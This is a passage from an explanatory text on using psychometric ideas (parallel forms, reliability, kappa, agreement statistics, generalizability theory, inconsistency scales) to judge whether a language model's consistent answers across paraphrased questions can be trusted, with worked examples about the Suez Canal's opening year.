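Test makers can correct for a harder form by equating the scores, but a checker can't do this with a single answer. If a clumsy wording leads a model to reply 1867, no formula can convert that year into the one the model would have given to a clearer wording. The checker can only find the clumsy wording and leave it out.

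### Two attempts from 2024

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to build parallel forms for language models by changing the objects in a set of false-belief tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

A false-belief task is a short story that tests whether the reader can follow what a character wrongly believes. In one story, an opaque bottle is full of beer but is labeled "wine". Mark reads the label and does not open the bottle. The model has to say what Mark thinks is in the bottle and what he will see when he looks inside. In the parallel form, the bottle contains wine and is labeled "beer", so both correct answers change. This form is more like a second problem about a bicycle than a reworded coat problem, and it needs an answer key.

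Li and colleagues measured consistency by a match rate, which is 1.00 when the results on the two forms match completely. Across nine models, the rate ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 for stories about mislabelled containers and from 0.70 to 1.00 for stories in which someone moves an object while the main character is away. There were only 20 stories of each kind, so small differences between models mean little.

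Some models had high match rates but low accuracy. On the stories about moved objects, a story counted as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. Mistral 7B had a match rate of 0.80 but an accuracy of 5 per cent, and ChatGPT had a match rate of 0.85 but an accuracy of 17.5 per cent. GPT-4 had a match rate of 1.00 and an accuracy of 85 per cent.

Low match rates are also hard to interpret. Llama 3 8B had the lowest, at 0.45, on the stories about containers. When Li and colleagues kept those stories the same and swapped only the order of the two answer options, its match rate was even lower, at 0.30. Its inconsistency may have had more to do with the letters A and B than with the characters' beliefs.

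Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, used paraphrases instead. Their personality test, TRAIT, consists of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations. Inspired by parallel-form reliability, they had GPT-3.5 write "twin questions" that kept the meaning but changed the wording, and counted how often a model's answer changed. Averaged over eight models, the answer changed in 24.5 per cent of cases for the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and in 16.8 per cent for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Reordering the options changed answers more often, in 33.5 and 28.2 per cent of cases respectively.

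The count of changed answers cannot show whether an answer changed because the model is sensitive to wording or because the reworded question had a slightly different meaning.

TRAIT also allows a rough comparison between rewording a question and writing a new one. Lee and colleagues based the test on short descriptions of personality and wrote five different situations for each. If a model had a settled level of agreeableness, its answers to the five situations should mostly agree. All five agreed for only 11.7 per cent of the agreeableness descriptions, and they split three to two for 51.9 per cent. These figures imply that two situations from the same description drew opposite answers about 46 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. Twin questions changed the answer about half as often, though that figure is an average over all five traits. A tester who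 used only the twins would have thought the models' agreeableness far more settled than it was.

The gap was probably smaller for narcissism, where all five answers pointed the same way for 61.2 per cent of the descriptions.

### What to check before comparing answers

A checker should inspect her wordings before she sees any replies. If she waits, she may be tempted to find fault only with the wording that produced the odd answer out, and by removing it she would create the agreement she was looking for. She can check that:

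- every wording is complete, and no two are identical or differ only in punctuation
- names, numbers, dates and units match the original, allowing for equivalents such as "a decade" and "10 years"
- negations and comparisons still run in the same direction
- "might" has not become "is", or the reverse
- each wording has only one natural reading, and it is the same one for all of them
- no wording does part of the work or gives a hint, as "In which year of the 1860s did the Suez Canal open?" would

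If a model wrote the paraphrases, a person or a different model should check them. The checker does not need to know the answer to the question, but should judge whether the same reply could be right for one wording and wrong for another. If it could, one of those two wordings must be removed.

Near-copies pass most of these checks most easily, so the checker also needs wordings that differ in vocabulary and sentence structure. If she asked for ten paraphrases and got repeats of only two, she has two wordings.

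Differences in difficulty are harder to spot by reading, but she can look for them with a trial like the test makers'. She doesn't know the answer to her own question, so she can try the same sentence patterns on questions whose answers she knows. For example, she might ask a model for the opening years of 200 other canals, bridges and railways, using each of her four patterns. If three patterns produce the right year about 90 per cent of the time and the fourth only 75 per cent, she has good reason to drop the fourth. The trial tests the patterns in general, so one that passes could still work poorly for her canal.

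## What agreement means for one model and one question

When a school gives an arithmetic test, the pupils are the object of measurement and the test is the instrument. In a paraphrase check, the object is the answer to the question, and the instrument is the model together with the checker's wordings of the question. Matching replies mean that this instrument is giving consistent readings.

### Test-taker or instrument

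Much of the work that applies psychometrics to language models treats the model as the test-taker. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* explicitly treats each model as an individual, gives it a test, and compares its score with its behaviour in realistic tasks. This approach suits a study of sexism, racism and morality in the models themselves.

Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a language model in a sense measures human language use, because it represents statistical regularities in what people write. This complicates measuring bias, since an erratic score may be the fault of the bias test or of the model. Models often represent words poorly if they were rare in the training text, for example, so even a well-designed test built on such words will give unsteady results. Similarly, if a checker asks about an obscure canal and the replies vary, her wordings may be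 unclear, or the model may have learned too little about the canal.

Other researchers explicitly treat the model as the instrument. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) takes the item as its "object of measurement" and calls the model and the prompt "instrumentation facets". A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the day of a test or the person who marks it.

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, compare the model to a coder, a research assistant who sorts texts into categories. Running one prompt several times is like having one coder sort the same texts again, and running several rewordings is like employing several coders. They warn that a highly stable model may be consistently wrong, but that low stability is a good indication of low accuracy. They are less careful in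 one table, where they write that high stability "suggests the construct being measured is valid", although in the accompanying text they call this indication "in no way definitive".

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates two questions about models that grade written answers. Researchers first test whether the model grades consistently, which requires no human grades. They compare its grades with people's only if it passes. A paraphrase check does not include that comparison.

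### Reliability depends on who or what is measured

A reliability coefficient describes an instrument as used on a particular group. The arithmetic test was just as precise in the school's top set, but its reliability fell from 0.60 to 0.20 there because the pupils were more alike.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found this with some of the best-known tasks in experimental psychology. In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points while ignoring the symbols above and below it. The flanker effect is the extra time they take when the surrounding arrows point the other way. Two groups of students did the task twice, three weeks apart. The typical error in a student's flanker effect was 15 milliseconds in both groups, but the reliability was 0.40 in one and 0.57 in the other. Each group had only about 50 students, so the coefficients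 are uncertain and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

In the first group, the students' plain reaction times, when all the arrows pointed the same way, had a larger error than the flanker cost (24 milliseconds) but a higher reliability (0.74). Some students are generally much quicker than others, and subtracting one reaction time from another removes most of that difference. The resulting flanker cost varies so little between students that even a small error makes their ranking unreliable. The paradox in the title is that experimenters favour tasks on which nearly everyone shows the same effect, which makes those tasks bad for telling people apart.

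Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the size of the error "absolute reliability" and the usual coefficient "relative reliability". Researchers tend to calculate relative reliability when they have absolute reliability in mind. The paper on judges may do this when it treats a low coefficient as a sign that a model can't grade. The coefficient could also be low because the answers the model graded were all about equally good.

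The reliability of a model's answers across two wordings depends on how much the true scores vary, as well as on the size of the random errors. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the opening years of 200 canals, bridges and railways, each in two wordings, and correlates the two sets of years. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 50 years and the random errors have one of 2 years, the reliability is 2,500/2,504, or 0.998. If she chooses only structures from around the 1860s, so that the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 years, the reliability falls to 9/13, or 0.69, even though the random errors are the same size.

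A checker with a single question has no variation in true scores, so Var(T) is zero. Reliability is then zero if the model's replies differ even slightly, and undefined (0/0) if they are identical. Psychometricians' usual coefficient is therefore uninformative here, but she can still measure how much the replies vary, which is Krajcsi's absolute reliability.

### Agreeing on 97 per cent with a correlation of 0.23

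Even with many questions, a coefficient can look alarming when the model is nearly always right. Suppose a researcher has an answer key for 1,000 questions, asks each in two wordings, and marks the replies:

| | Right in wording 2 | Wrong in wording 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in wording 1 | 965 | 15 | 980 |
| Wrong in wording 1 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Each wording is 98 per cent accurate. The two marks agree on 970 questions, or 97 per cent. To get the correlation, she scores right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0. The covariance is 0.965 − 0.98², or 0.0046, and each column has a variance of 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196. The correlation is therefore 0.0046/0.0196, or about 0.23.

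Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, gives the same figure. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each used the categories as often as they actually did:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high here, at 0.98² + 0.02², or 0.9608, because two wordings that are each right 98 per cent of the time would usually both be right even if their results were independent. Observed agreement is 0.97, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23.

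Both figures are low because correctness, like the flanker effect, hardly varies. If the model were right on only half of the questions and its marks still differed on 30, the correlation and kappa would both be 0.94.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe a real case in which two examiners inspected the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88 per cent), 52 of them "yes" and one "no", but kappa was 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the agreed cases were 27 "yes" and 26 "no". The number of agreements stayed at 53, but kappa rose to 0.77.

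One remedy is to report agreement separately for each category. For the dogs, it was 94 per cent for "yes" and 22 per cent for "no". For the 1,000 questions, it is 98.5 per cent for right answers and 25 per cent for wrong ones. In this example, the 25 per cent means that of the 20 questions the model gets wrong in one wording, it also gets 5 wrong in the other.

Another remedy is the coefficient AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement even when one category was very common, while kappa became misleading once a category made up more than about 60 per cent of cases. AC1 for the 1,000 questions is 0.97. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative despite high agreement. If the model got 960 questions right in both wordings, 40 right in only one, and none wrong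 in both, the marks would agree on 96 per cent of questions, but kappa would be −0.02.

The 0.97 and the 0.23 are both informative. Rewording seldom changes the mark, which is why agreement is 97 per cent. But the model's mistakes in wording 1 are a poor guide to which questions it will get wrong in wording 2, and the 0.23 reflects that.

All the figures in this example compare marks, so they depend on an answer key. Without a key, the researcher can still compare the replies themselves. These would match on 96.5 to 97 per cent of the questions, depending on whether the model repeats its mistakes on the five it gets wrong in both wordings. She couldn't tell those five from the 965 it gets right.

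### Measuring agreement on a single question

The checker with one question has several replies to compare and no key. She can summarise them in three common ways:

- The share of the commonest answer is the number of replies that give it, divided by the number of replies.
- Pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of replies that match.
- Entropy measures how spread out the replies are. For each answer, she multiplies its share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. Entropy is zero when all the replies match and 1 when they split evenly between two answers.

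For four replies about the canal, they come out as follows:

| Replies | Share of the commonest answer | Pairwise agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869, 1869, 1869, 1869 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1869, 1869, 1869, 1867 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1869, 1869, 1867, 1867 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1869, 1869, 1867, 1871 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.50 |

The share is the easiest to understand, but it ignores how the other replies are distributed, so it is the same in the last two rows.

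The share of the most common answer is also too high on average when there are few wordings. Suppose the model is completely undecided and answers 1869 or 1867 with equal probability, so the true share of each is 0.50. With a single reply, the most common answer always has a share of 1.00. With four replies, the split is four to none in 2 cases out of 16, three to one in 8, and two to two in 6, so the average share is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 with 12 replies and 0.54 with 100. The average is too high because the checker counts whichever answer comes out ahead instead of choosing one in advance, and that answer is often ahead partly by luck.

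The bias is smaller when the model strongly favours one answer. If it answers 1869 with a probability of 0.80, sets of four replies have an average share of 0.81. The share therefore overstates agreement most when the model is guessing between answers, which is when the checker most needs a warning. Entropy is biased downward. Sets of four replies from the undecided model have an average entropy of 0.78, although the true value is 1.

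*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that the share is biased upward for any limited number of replies, unless the model always gives the same answer. It also shows that pairwise agreement is unbiased: on average, it equals the probability that two fresh replies match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. For the undecided model, this is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50, exactly the same as the four-reply average. For the model with a clear favourite, it is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.

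The probability of the most likely answer lies between the rate at which two fresh replies match and the square root of that rate. If two replies match 68 per cent of the time, the most likely answer has a probability between 0.68 and 0.82. The proof requires the replies to be independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't apply if the checker asks every wording of the question in one conversation.

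An unbiased statistic can still be very imprecise. If only 47 per cent of fair wordings gave the answer 1869, four wordings chosen at random would all give it about 5 per cent of the time. Four matching replies therefore can't safely rule out that half of the untried wordings would give a different answer. With twelve matching replies, the share that can't safely be ruled out falls to roughly a fifth.

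None of the three statistics depends on the correct year. Khanbayov and Kurban imagine one model that gives varying answers, most often the right one, and another that always gives the same wrong answer. All three statistics would rank the second model higher.

### How many wordings and how many repeats

A checker with 12 calls to a model could ask one wording 12 times, four wordings three times each, or 12 wordings once each. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, helps her choose. It divides the variation into variance components, one for each source, whereas classical test theory puts all random error into a single term, E. Researchers estimate the components in a "G study" and then use them in a "D study" (D for decision) to plan later measurements.

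For a set of questions, *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation between questions, between wordings of one question, and between runs of one wording. The wordings are "nested" within questions, meaning that each wording belongs to only one question. With only one question, there is no variation between questions, so only the variation between wordings and between runs remains.

Suppose the checker scores a reply as 1 if it is 1869 and as 0 if it is anything else. She should choose the year before she sees the replies, or she will bring back the bias of the commonest answer. A single score is then

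Y = m + W + S

where m is the average over all fair wordings, W is how far this wording's own long-run average departs from m, and S is the remaining chance variation from one reply to the next. Let W have a variance of Vw and S a variance of Vs. She uses nw wordings and asks each ns times in fresh sessions.

The average of her scores is m plus the average of the W terms plus the average of the S terms. There are nw separate values of W, so their average has a variance of Vw/nw. There are nw × ns separate values of S, so theirs has a variance of Vs/(nw × ns). If all these values are unrelated, the variances add:

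Error variance of the average = Vw/nw + Vs/(nw × ns)

Repeating a wording reduces only the second term. Adding a wording reduces both.

Suppose, for example, that the model always answers 1869 for three quarters of fair wordings and answers 1869 with probability 0.60 for each of the rest. The long-run share of 1869 answers is then 0.90, Vw is 0.03 and Vs is 0.06.

| How she uses 12 calls | Wording term | Sampling term | Error variance | Typical error in the share |
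|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 12 times | 0.0300 | 0.0050 | 0.0350 | 0.19 |
| 4 wordings, 3 times each | 0.0075 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |
| 12 wordings, once each | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 | 0.09 |

The sampling term is the same in every row because the total number of calls is the same. If the checker uses only one wording, she has a three in four chance of picking one that yields 1869 in all twelve calls. She would then estimate the share at 1.00, when it is 0.90. Otherwise she picks a troublesome wording and gets a share of around 0.60. Repeating that wording a thousand more times would not bring her estimate closer to 0.90.

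Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar advantage with charts. They drew the same data in eight styles and asked three models that can read images a question about each chart. The most common answer across the eight charts was correct more often than the most common answer across eight repeated samples from one chart, and agreement across charts better predicted which answers were right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the charts were artificial, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current models or to reworded text.

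Their charts also show that the kind of variation matters more than the number of versions. The charts varied in ten features, including colours, font and the software that drew them. The software caused more than twice as much disagreement as any other feature. Similarly, 12 wordings that differ only in punctuation may share nearly the same W. Dividing Vw by 12 would then make the checker's error look much smaller than it is.

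#### Separating wording from chance

Asking 12 wordings once each gives the most precise average, but the variance of the scores, about 0.09, would be the sum of Vw and Vs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises studies that take one sample from each prompt and attribute all the differences to the prompts. A researcher who did this with the canal question would make the effect of wording look three times as large as it is.

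A few repeats reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) explains that the average for each wording still contains some sampling noise. With three repeats, the averages have a variance of 0.03 + 0.06/3, or 0.05, which is still two thirds too high. To correct this, the checker can estimate Vs from the differences among replies to the same wording, divide it by three, and subtract the result from the variance of the averages. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly notes that if a model answers each test item only once, nobody can tell whether an item is unusually hard for that model or the reply was unlucky.

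*Brittlebench* handles the problem by treating its figure for prompts as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separately estimates how much each model's answers to each question vary with sampling and with wording. To measure the effect of sampling, it gives the model one standard wording with ten different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choice of words. To measure the effect of wording, it uses 30 variants, which combine three tones with ten persona descriptions, at a temperature of zero.

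The canal example shows two drawbacks of the design. Three quarters of the wordings have no sampling variation, so a researcher who repeats only one would probably conclude that chance has no effect. At a temperature of zero, the model would give its most likely answer, 1869, to every wording, so the difference between wordings with stable answers and those with varying answers would disappear. To see both the sampling variation and the difference between wordings, the checker has to repeat several wordings at her usual temperature.

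If a model gives fewer than two valid replies, the study also sensibly treats the sampling variation as undefined, not as zero. Otherwise a model that refused to answer would look perfectly stable.

In practice, a new wording costs more than a repeat because someone has to write it and check that it asks the same thing. Suppose it costs as much as eight calls. The best number of repeats is then √(8 × Vs/Vw) = √16 = 4. With a budget worth 96 calls, she could prepare eight wordings and ask each four times, for an error variance of 0.0056. If she asked each wording only once, she could prepare ten, for an error variance of 0.0090.

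She can't plan this precisely from a dozen replies, because estimates of Vw and Vs from so few are very rough. If all 12 replies match, both estimates are zero, though the true values may not be. A trial on many similar questions would give steadier estimates, but they would apply only if the new question behaves like the old ones.

#### What more wordings leave unchanged

The formula also requires all the wordings to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method constant across variants. Prompting the model for only a year and prompting it to reason first are different procedures, so a difference between their results should not be counted in Vw.

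The same paper distinguishes random sources of variation from fixed ones. Wordings and repeats are random because the researcher draws them from many possible ones, and their effects shrink as she averages over more of them. The model and the temperature are fixed within a study, so their effects stay the same however many replies she collects. She can reduce these effects only by combining studies that use different models or settings. Otherwise, she should report how much the result depends on the model and temperature.

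An error that affects all wordings equally is part of m, so it appears in neither term of the formula.

### Inconsistency scales for a single respondent

The psychometric tool most similar to a paraphrase check is a scale that checks for contradictions within one person's answers. It doesn't require an answer key, so a clinic can use it to judge whether a patient read a long questionnaire.

The best-known example is in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2 (MMPI-2), which has 567 true-or-false statements. Its Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) counts the pairs of similar or opposite statements that a person answers inconsistently. Someone who agrees that she sleeps well and later agrees that she is awake most of the night adds to her score. *Pain management program outcomes in veterans with chronic pain* discarded the results of people who scored 80 or more on VRIN,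 which is at least three standard deviations above the average of 50. This rule and a second one, about rarely endorsed statements, removed 16 people.

The "psychometric synonyms" index does something similar for questionnaires that have no such scale. The analyst finds pairs of items that correlate strongly across all respondents, then correlates one person's answers to the first item in each pair with their answers to the second. The correlation is clearly positive for an attentive person and close to zero for someone who answers at random. Unlike a reliability coefficient, this correlation can describe a single respondent, but the analyst needs a group to find the pairs and many pairs to calculate it.

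Such scales can detect carelessness very well if they have enough pairs. Suppose a questionnaire contains 20 pairs of statements that mean nearly the same, and the tester flags anyone who contradicts herself on five or more. A person who tosses a coin for every answer will contradict herself on about ten pairs, and the tester will flag her more than 99 per cent of the time. An attentive person who has a 5 per cent chance of slipping on each pair will be flagged about once in 400 tests. Someone who reads each statement carefully in order to claim every symptom of depression will not contradict herself on any pair, so the tester will not flag her.

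People can also be careless in a consistent way. *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses* distinguishes random responding from fixed responding, in which a person gives the same answer to every item. Random responding lowers a questionnaire's measured reliability, while fixed responding raises it if all the items are worded in the same direction, because the answers agree perfectly. The MMPI-2 has a separate scale, True Response Inconsistency (TRIN), to detect people who answer "true" or "false" regardless of the statement. The same problem can affect paraphrase checks on yes-or-no questions, because a model that tends to say yes is likely to pass any paraphrase that keeps yes as the expected answer.

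Psychologists detect faking by looking at what people claim, not at whether they contradict themselves. The MMPI-2 and its shorter revision have separate scales for exaggerated and concealed symptoms. These scales can also give misleading results, because people with many real symptoms may score high too. *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* therefore excluded patients who gave random or fixed answers, but planned to exclude apparent exaggerators only if their scores were extreme, and nobody scored that high.

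*Detection of malingering* tested the Chinese version of a structured interview for feigned mental illness that has both kinds of subscale. Four subscales based on exaggeration, such as claiming unusually many or unusually severe symptoms, identified feigners better than the subscales based on inconsistent answers.

Questionnaires about symptoms can detect malingering at high rates, at least in the laboratory. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) has 75 items on subjects such as psychosis, memory loss and low intelligence. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* reports that the SIMS total score detected 95.6 per cent of malingering in research on college students told either to malinger or to answer honestly. The review cautions that little is known about how well the SIMS works outside such experiments. The SIMS can do this because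 its authors had outside knowledge of what malingerers tend to claim, and comparing a person's answers with one another does not supply that kind of knowledge.

Like VRIN, a paraphrase check can catch random answers but not consistent false ones. A model that has learned almost nothing about a canal may answer like someone tossing a coin, and its replies will often vary. But if the model learned the wrong year from its training text, its replies will match as well as a careful faker's, even though it has no intention to deceive.

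The check is also much shorter than VRIN, which uses many pairs of statements to measure how carefully someone answered the whole questionnaire. A checker who asks one question about the Suez Canal in four wordings has only six pairs of replies. If she asked the model 200 questions in two wordings each, she could estimate how often it contradicts itself in general, as VRIN does for a person, and could tell whether a contradiction about the canal was typical of the model.

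## Why a stable answer can still be wrong

A model that learned a wrong year in training can give that year however the question is worded. A researcher with an answer key can measure how much such mistakes add to a model's consistency. In the equation X = C + B + E, these mistakes are B, the difference between the true score and the correct value C.

Suppose she asks a model for the opening years of several hundred bridges that opened within a few years of one another, so the correct years have a variance of only 4. The model has learned the wrong dates for many of them. These mistakes have a variance of 5 across bridges and are unrelated to the correct years. Random error adds 1, so the replies have a variance of 10.

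If she asks every question again in a parallel wording, C and B stay the same and only E changes. The two sets of replies therefore correlate at (4 + 5)/10, a reliability of 0.90. The replies and the correct years have only C in common, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/√(10 × 4), or 0.63.

Correcting all the mistaken dates would remove B. The reliability would fall to 4/5, or 0.80, while the correlation with the correct years would rise to 4/√(5 × 4), or 0.89. A tester who looked only at reliability would conclude that the corrections had made the model worse.

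Tests for people contain systematic errors too. Lee and Harris give the example of a mathematical computation test in which verbal skills affect scores, so good readers may gain marks on every form. They call such influences threats to validity and note that these rarely affect estimates of reliability under classical test theory. According to *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2010), the 1999 edition of the American testing standards likewise treated measurement error solely as random fluctuation. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in language models that grade answers. If a model always picks whichever of two answers comes first, a reliability analysis misses the bias because it is the same each time.

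### A ceiling but no floor

Random error limits how closely scores can follow anything else. Let Y be the outcome that the scores should follow, such as the correct years. Random error is unrelated to Y, so the covariance of X with Y is the same as the covariance of T with Y. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

Corr(X, Y) = Corr(T, Y) × √(Var(T)/Var(X)) = Corr(T, Y) × √reliability

Since Corr(T, Y) cannot exceed 1, Corr(X, Y) cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. For the bridges, this ceiling is √0.90, or 0.95. The actual correlation is about 0.63 (0.67 × 0.95) because the true scores correlate with the correct years at only 0.67.

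There is no matching floor. If the true scores keep their variance of 9 but the split between C and B changes, the reliability stays at 0.90 while the validity can be almost anything below the ceiling:

| Variance of correct values | Variance of systematic errors | Reliability | Correlation with correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
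| 0.1 | 8.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Real tests often correlate with outside criteria far less than their reliability would allow. Ennis (1999) reports in *Test Reliability* that consistency indices are often above 0.9, while correlations with readily available criteria range from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

Raising a test's reliability can lower its validity. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* credits Gulliksen with discovering this in 1945. Suppose a test has ten equally hard problems, half of the pupils solve each one, and ability follows a bell curve. If success on each problem depends equally on ability and luck, the total score has a reliability of 0.83 and correlates with ability at 0.89. If luck plays no part, the same half of the pupils solve every problem, so everyone scores either 0 or 10. The reliability rises to 1, but the test no longer separates the best pupil from one just above the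 middle, and the correlation with ability falls to 0.80.

Correlations are also unaffected by an error that is the same for every question. A model that dated every bridge two years too early could have the highest possible correlation even though all its dates were wrong.

### Known, believed and guessed

Someone checking a fact needs to know how often a stable answer is wrong, and a correlation doesn't measure that. For example, a model might be asked 1,000 questions with four options each. It has learned the right answer to 800 of them and a wrong answer to 60, and it gives those answers however the question is worded. On the other 140, it guesses again for each wording, with each option equally likely. The checker has no answer key and accepts an answer only if the model gives it for all her wordings.

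With one wording, she accepts every answer, and 165 of them are wrong. These are the 60 false beliefs and 105 of the guesses, or three quarters. With two wordings, the second guess matches the first a quarter of the time, so she still accepts the answers to 35 of the guessed questions, and about 26 of those answers are wrong. Each further wording cuts the number of guessed questions with unanimous answers to a quarter of what it was.

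| Wordings | Unanimous questions | Wrong among them | Error rate | Share of wrong answers that are false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 895 | 86 | 9.6% | 70% |
| 4 | 862 | 62 | 7.1% | 97% |
| No limit | 860 | 60 | 7.0% | 100% |

The second wording removes almost half of the wrong answers. After four wordings, nearly all the remaining wrong answers come from false beliefs, which rewording does not affect. However many wordings she adds, the error rate cannot fall below 60/860, or 7.0 per cent.

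That limit is the number of false beliefs divided by the total number of false beliefs and known answers. Out of 1,000 more obscure questions, the model might know the answers to 200, hold false beliefs about 60 and guess on the other 740. The limit would then be 60/260, or 23 per cent. A unanimous answer to one of these questions would look just like a unanimous answer to an easy one, so a checker with a single question cannot infer the error rate from the replies without knowing what kind of question it is.

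The false beliefs also make the model look more reliable. If a researcher marked the replies to two wordings against an answer key, the two sets of marks would have a correlation of 0.81. If the model guessed on those 60 questions instead, a quarter of the guesses would be right, so its accuracy would rise from 83.5 to 85 per cent, but the correlation would fall to 0.71.

#### What the example assumes

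These figures depend on several assumptions:

- All wordings of a question have the same correct option.
- The model never slips on a question it knows.
- A false belief survives every rewording.
- Guesses are spread evenly over the options and are independent of one another.
- Every question is known, believed or guessed, with nothing in between.

A model's guesses may well not be spread evenly across the options. Suppose that when the model does not know the answer, it picks option A with probability 0.70 and each of the others with probability 0.10. Its guesses will then often match across wordings. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any letter, the error rate after four wordings is 9.5 per cent, about the same as after two wordings with even guesses.

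Occasional slips can raise the error rate among unanimous answers as more wordings are added. If the model gives a wrong answer in 2 per cent of wordings to questions it otherwise answers correctly, the error rate is 7.7 per cent with four wordings, 8.7 per cent with twelve and 17 per cent with fifty. Each extra wording is another chance for a slip, which removes a correct answer from the unanimous group, while all the false beliefs stay in it. The rate rises only if the false beliefs are more stable across wordings than the correct answers. If both vary equally often, it stays close to 7.0 per cent.

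*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar calculation to show that confidence in a hypothesis can fall as the evidence for it appears to get stronger. This happens because a long unbroken run of agreement may point to a systemic failure that affects all the evidence at once. Even a low rate of such failures makes high confidence very hard to reach. Gunn and colleagues apply this reasoning to archaeological finds, legal evidence and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. Some analyses of the prime-number tests had understated the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

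### Disagreement and agreement

If a model gives different answers to two fair paraphrases of a question, at least one answer is wrong, but matching answers may both be wrong too. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) states this asymmetry for two experts who take the same test. Any disagreement means that at least one of them has made a mistake, but if they agree on every answer, their score could still be anything from all right to all wrong.

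The amount of agreement between replies limits how many can be correct. If five wordings produce 1869 three times and 1867 twice, at most three replies are right, and possibly none. If all five match, either all are right or all are wrong. The share of replies that give the most common answer is therefore an upper limit on the share that are correct, much as the square root of reliability is an upper limit on validity, and neither sets a lower limit.

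Corrada-Emmanuel shows how little the replies alone can rule out. In one example, a classifier, which may be a person or a program, sorts ten items into two groups, a and b. A complete evaluation would state how many items really belong to a, and how many items from each group the classifier labelled correctly. Before anyone sees the replies, 286 combinations of these numbers are possible. Knowing that the classifier labelled four items a and six items b reduces these to 35, which still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

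Disagreement between two classifiers rules out more possible scores. If they label the same ten items and differ on three, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those three. Together they have made at least three mistakes, so they cannot both have scored nine or more. A user who requires nine from each can set an alarm that goes off when they differ on three or more items, without needing an answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes such "no-knowledge alarms" for language models that grade other models' work. The alarm would stay silent if both graders gave the same wrong label to all ten items.

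Some theorems show that agreement implies accuracy, but only under an added assumption. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, consider two experts who exchange estimates until they nearly agree. Without that assumption, their final estimate may be far from the one they would reach by sharing all their information. For example, suppose two coins are tossed, each expert sees a different one, and both estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50 per cent, so they agree at once, though together they have enough information to be certain.

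Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy if each piece of the experts' information is worth less to someone who already has the others. They define accuracy as closeness to what the experts would conclude if they pooled everything they know. Two fresh sessions with one model draw on the same training, so they have nothing to pool. Even if the theorem applied to them, the checker could not use it to find out whether the training had given the model the right year.

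### When agreement is enough

Khanbayov and Kurban derive a condition on how a model's wrong answers are distributed. When it holds, a checker can infer from agreement alone that the most common answer is right.

Let p be the probability that the model gives the correct answer to a randomly chosen fair wording, and let w be the probability of its most likely wrong answer. All the wrong answers together have a probability of 1 − p. Now assume that the most likely wrong answer has at most 1/L of this:

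w ≤ (1 − p)/L

If the most common answer in the long run is wrong, its share is w. Since p cannot be negative, (1 − p)/L is at most 1/L, and so is w. The most common answer must therefore be correct if its share is above 1/L.

With L = 2, no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the model's mistakes, so any answer with a share above one half is right. With L = 3, a share above one third is enough. If a model gives the correct answer, 1869, with a probability of 0.40, and 1867, 1868 and 1870 with a probability of 0.20 each, then L is 3 because the mistakes are split evenly among three wrong answers. The share for 1869 is above one third, so it meets the threshold even though most replies are wrong.

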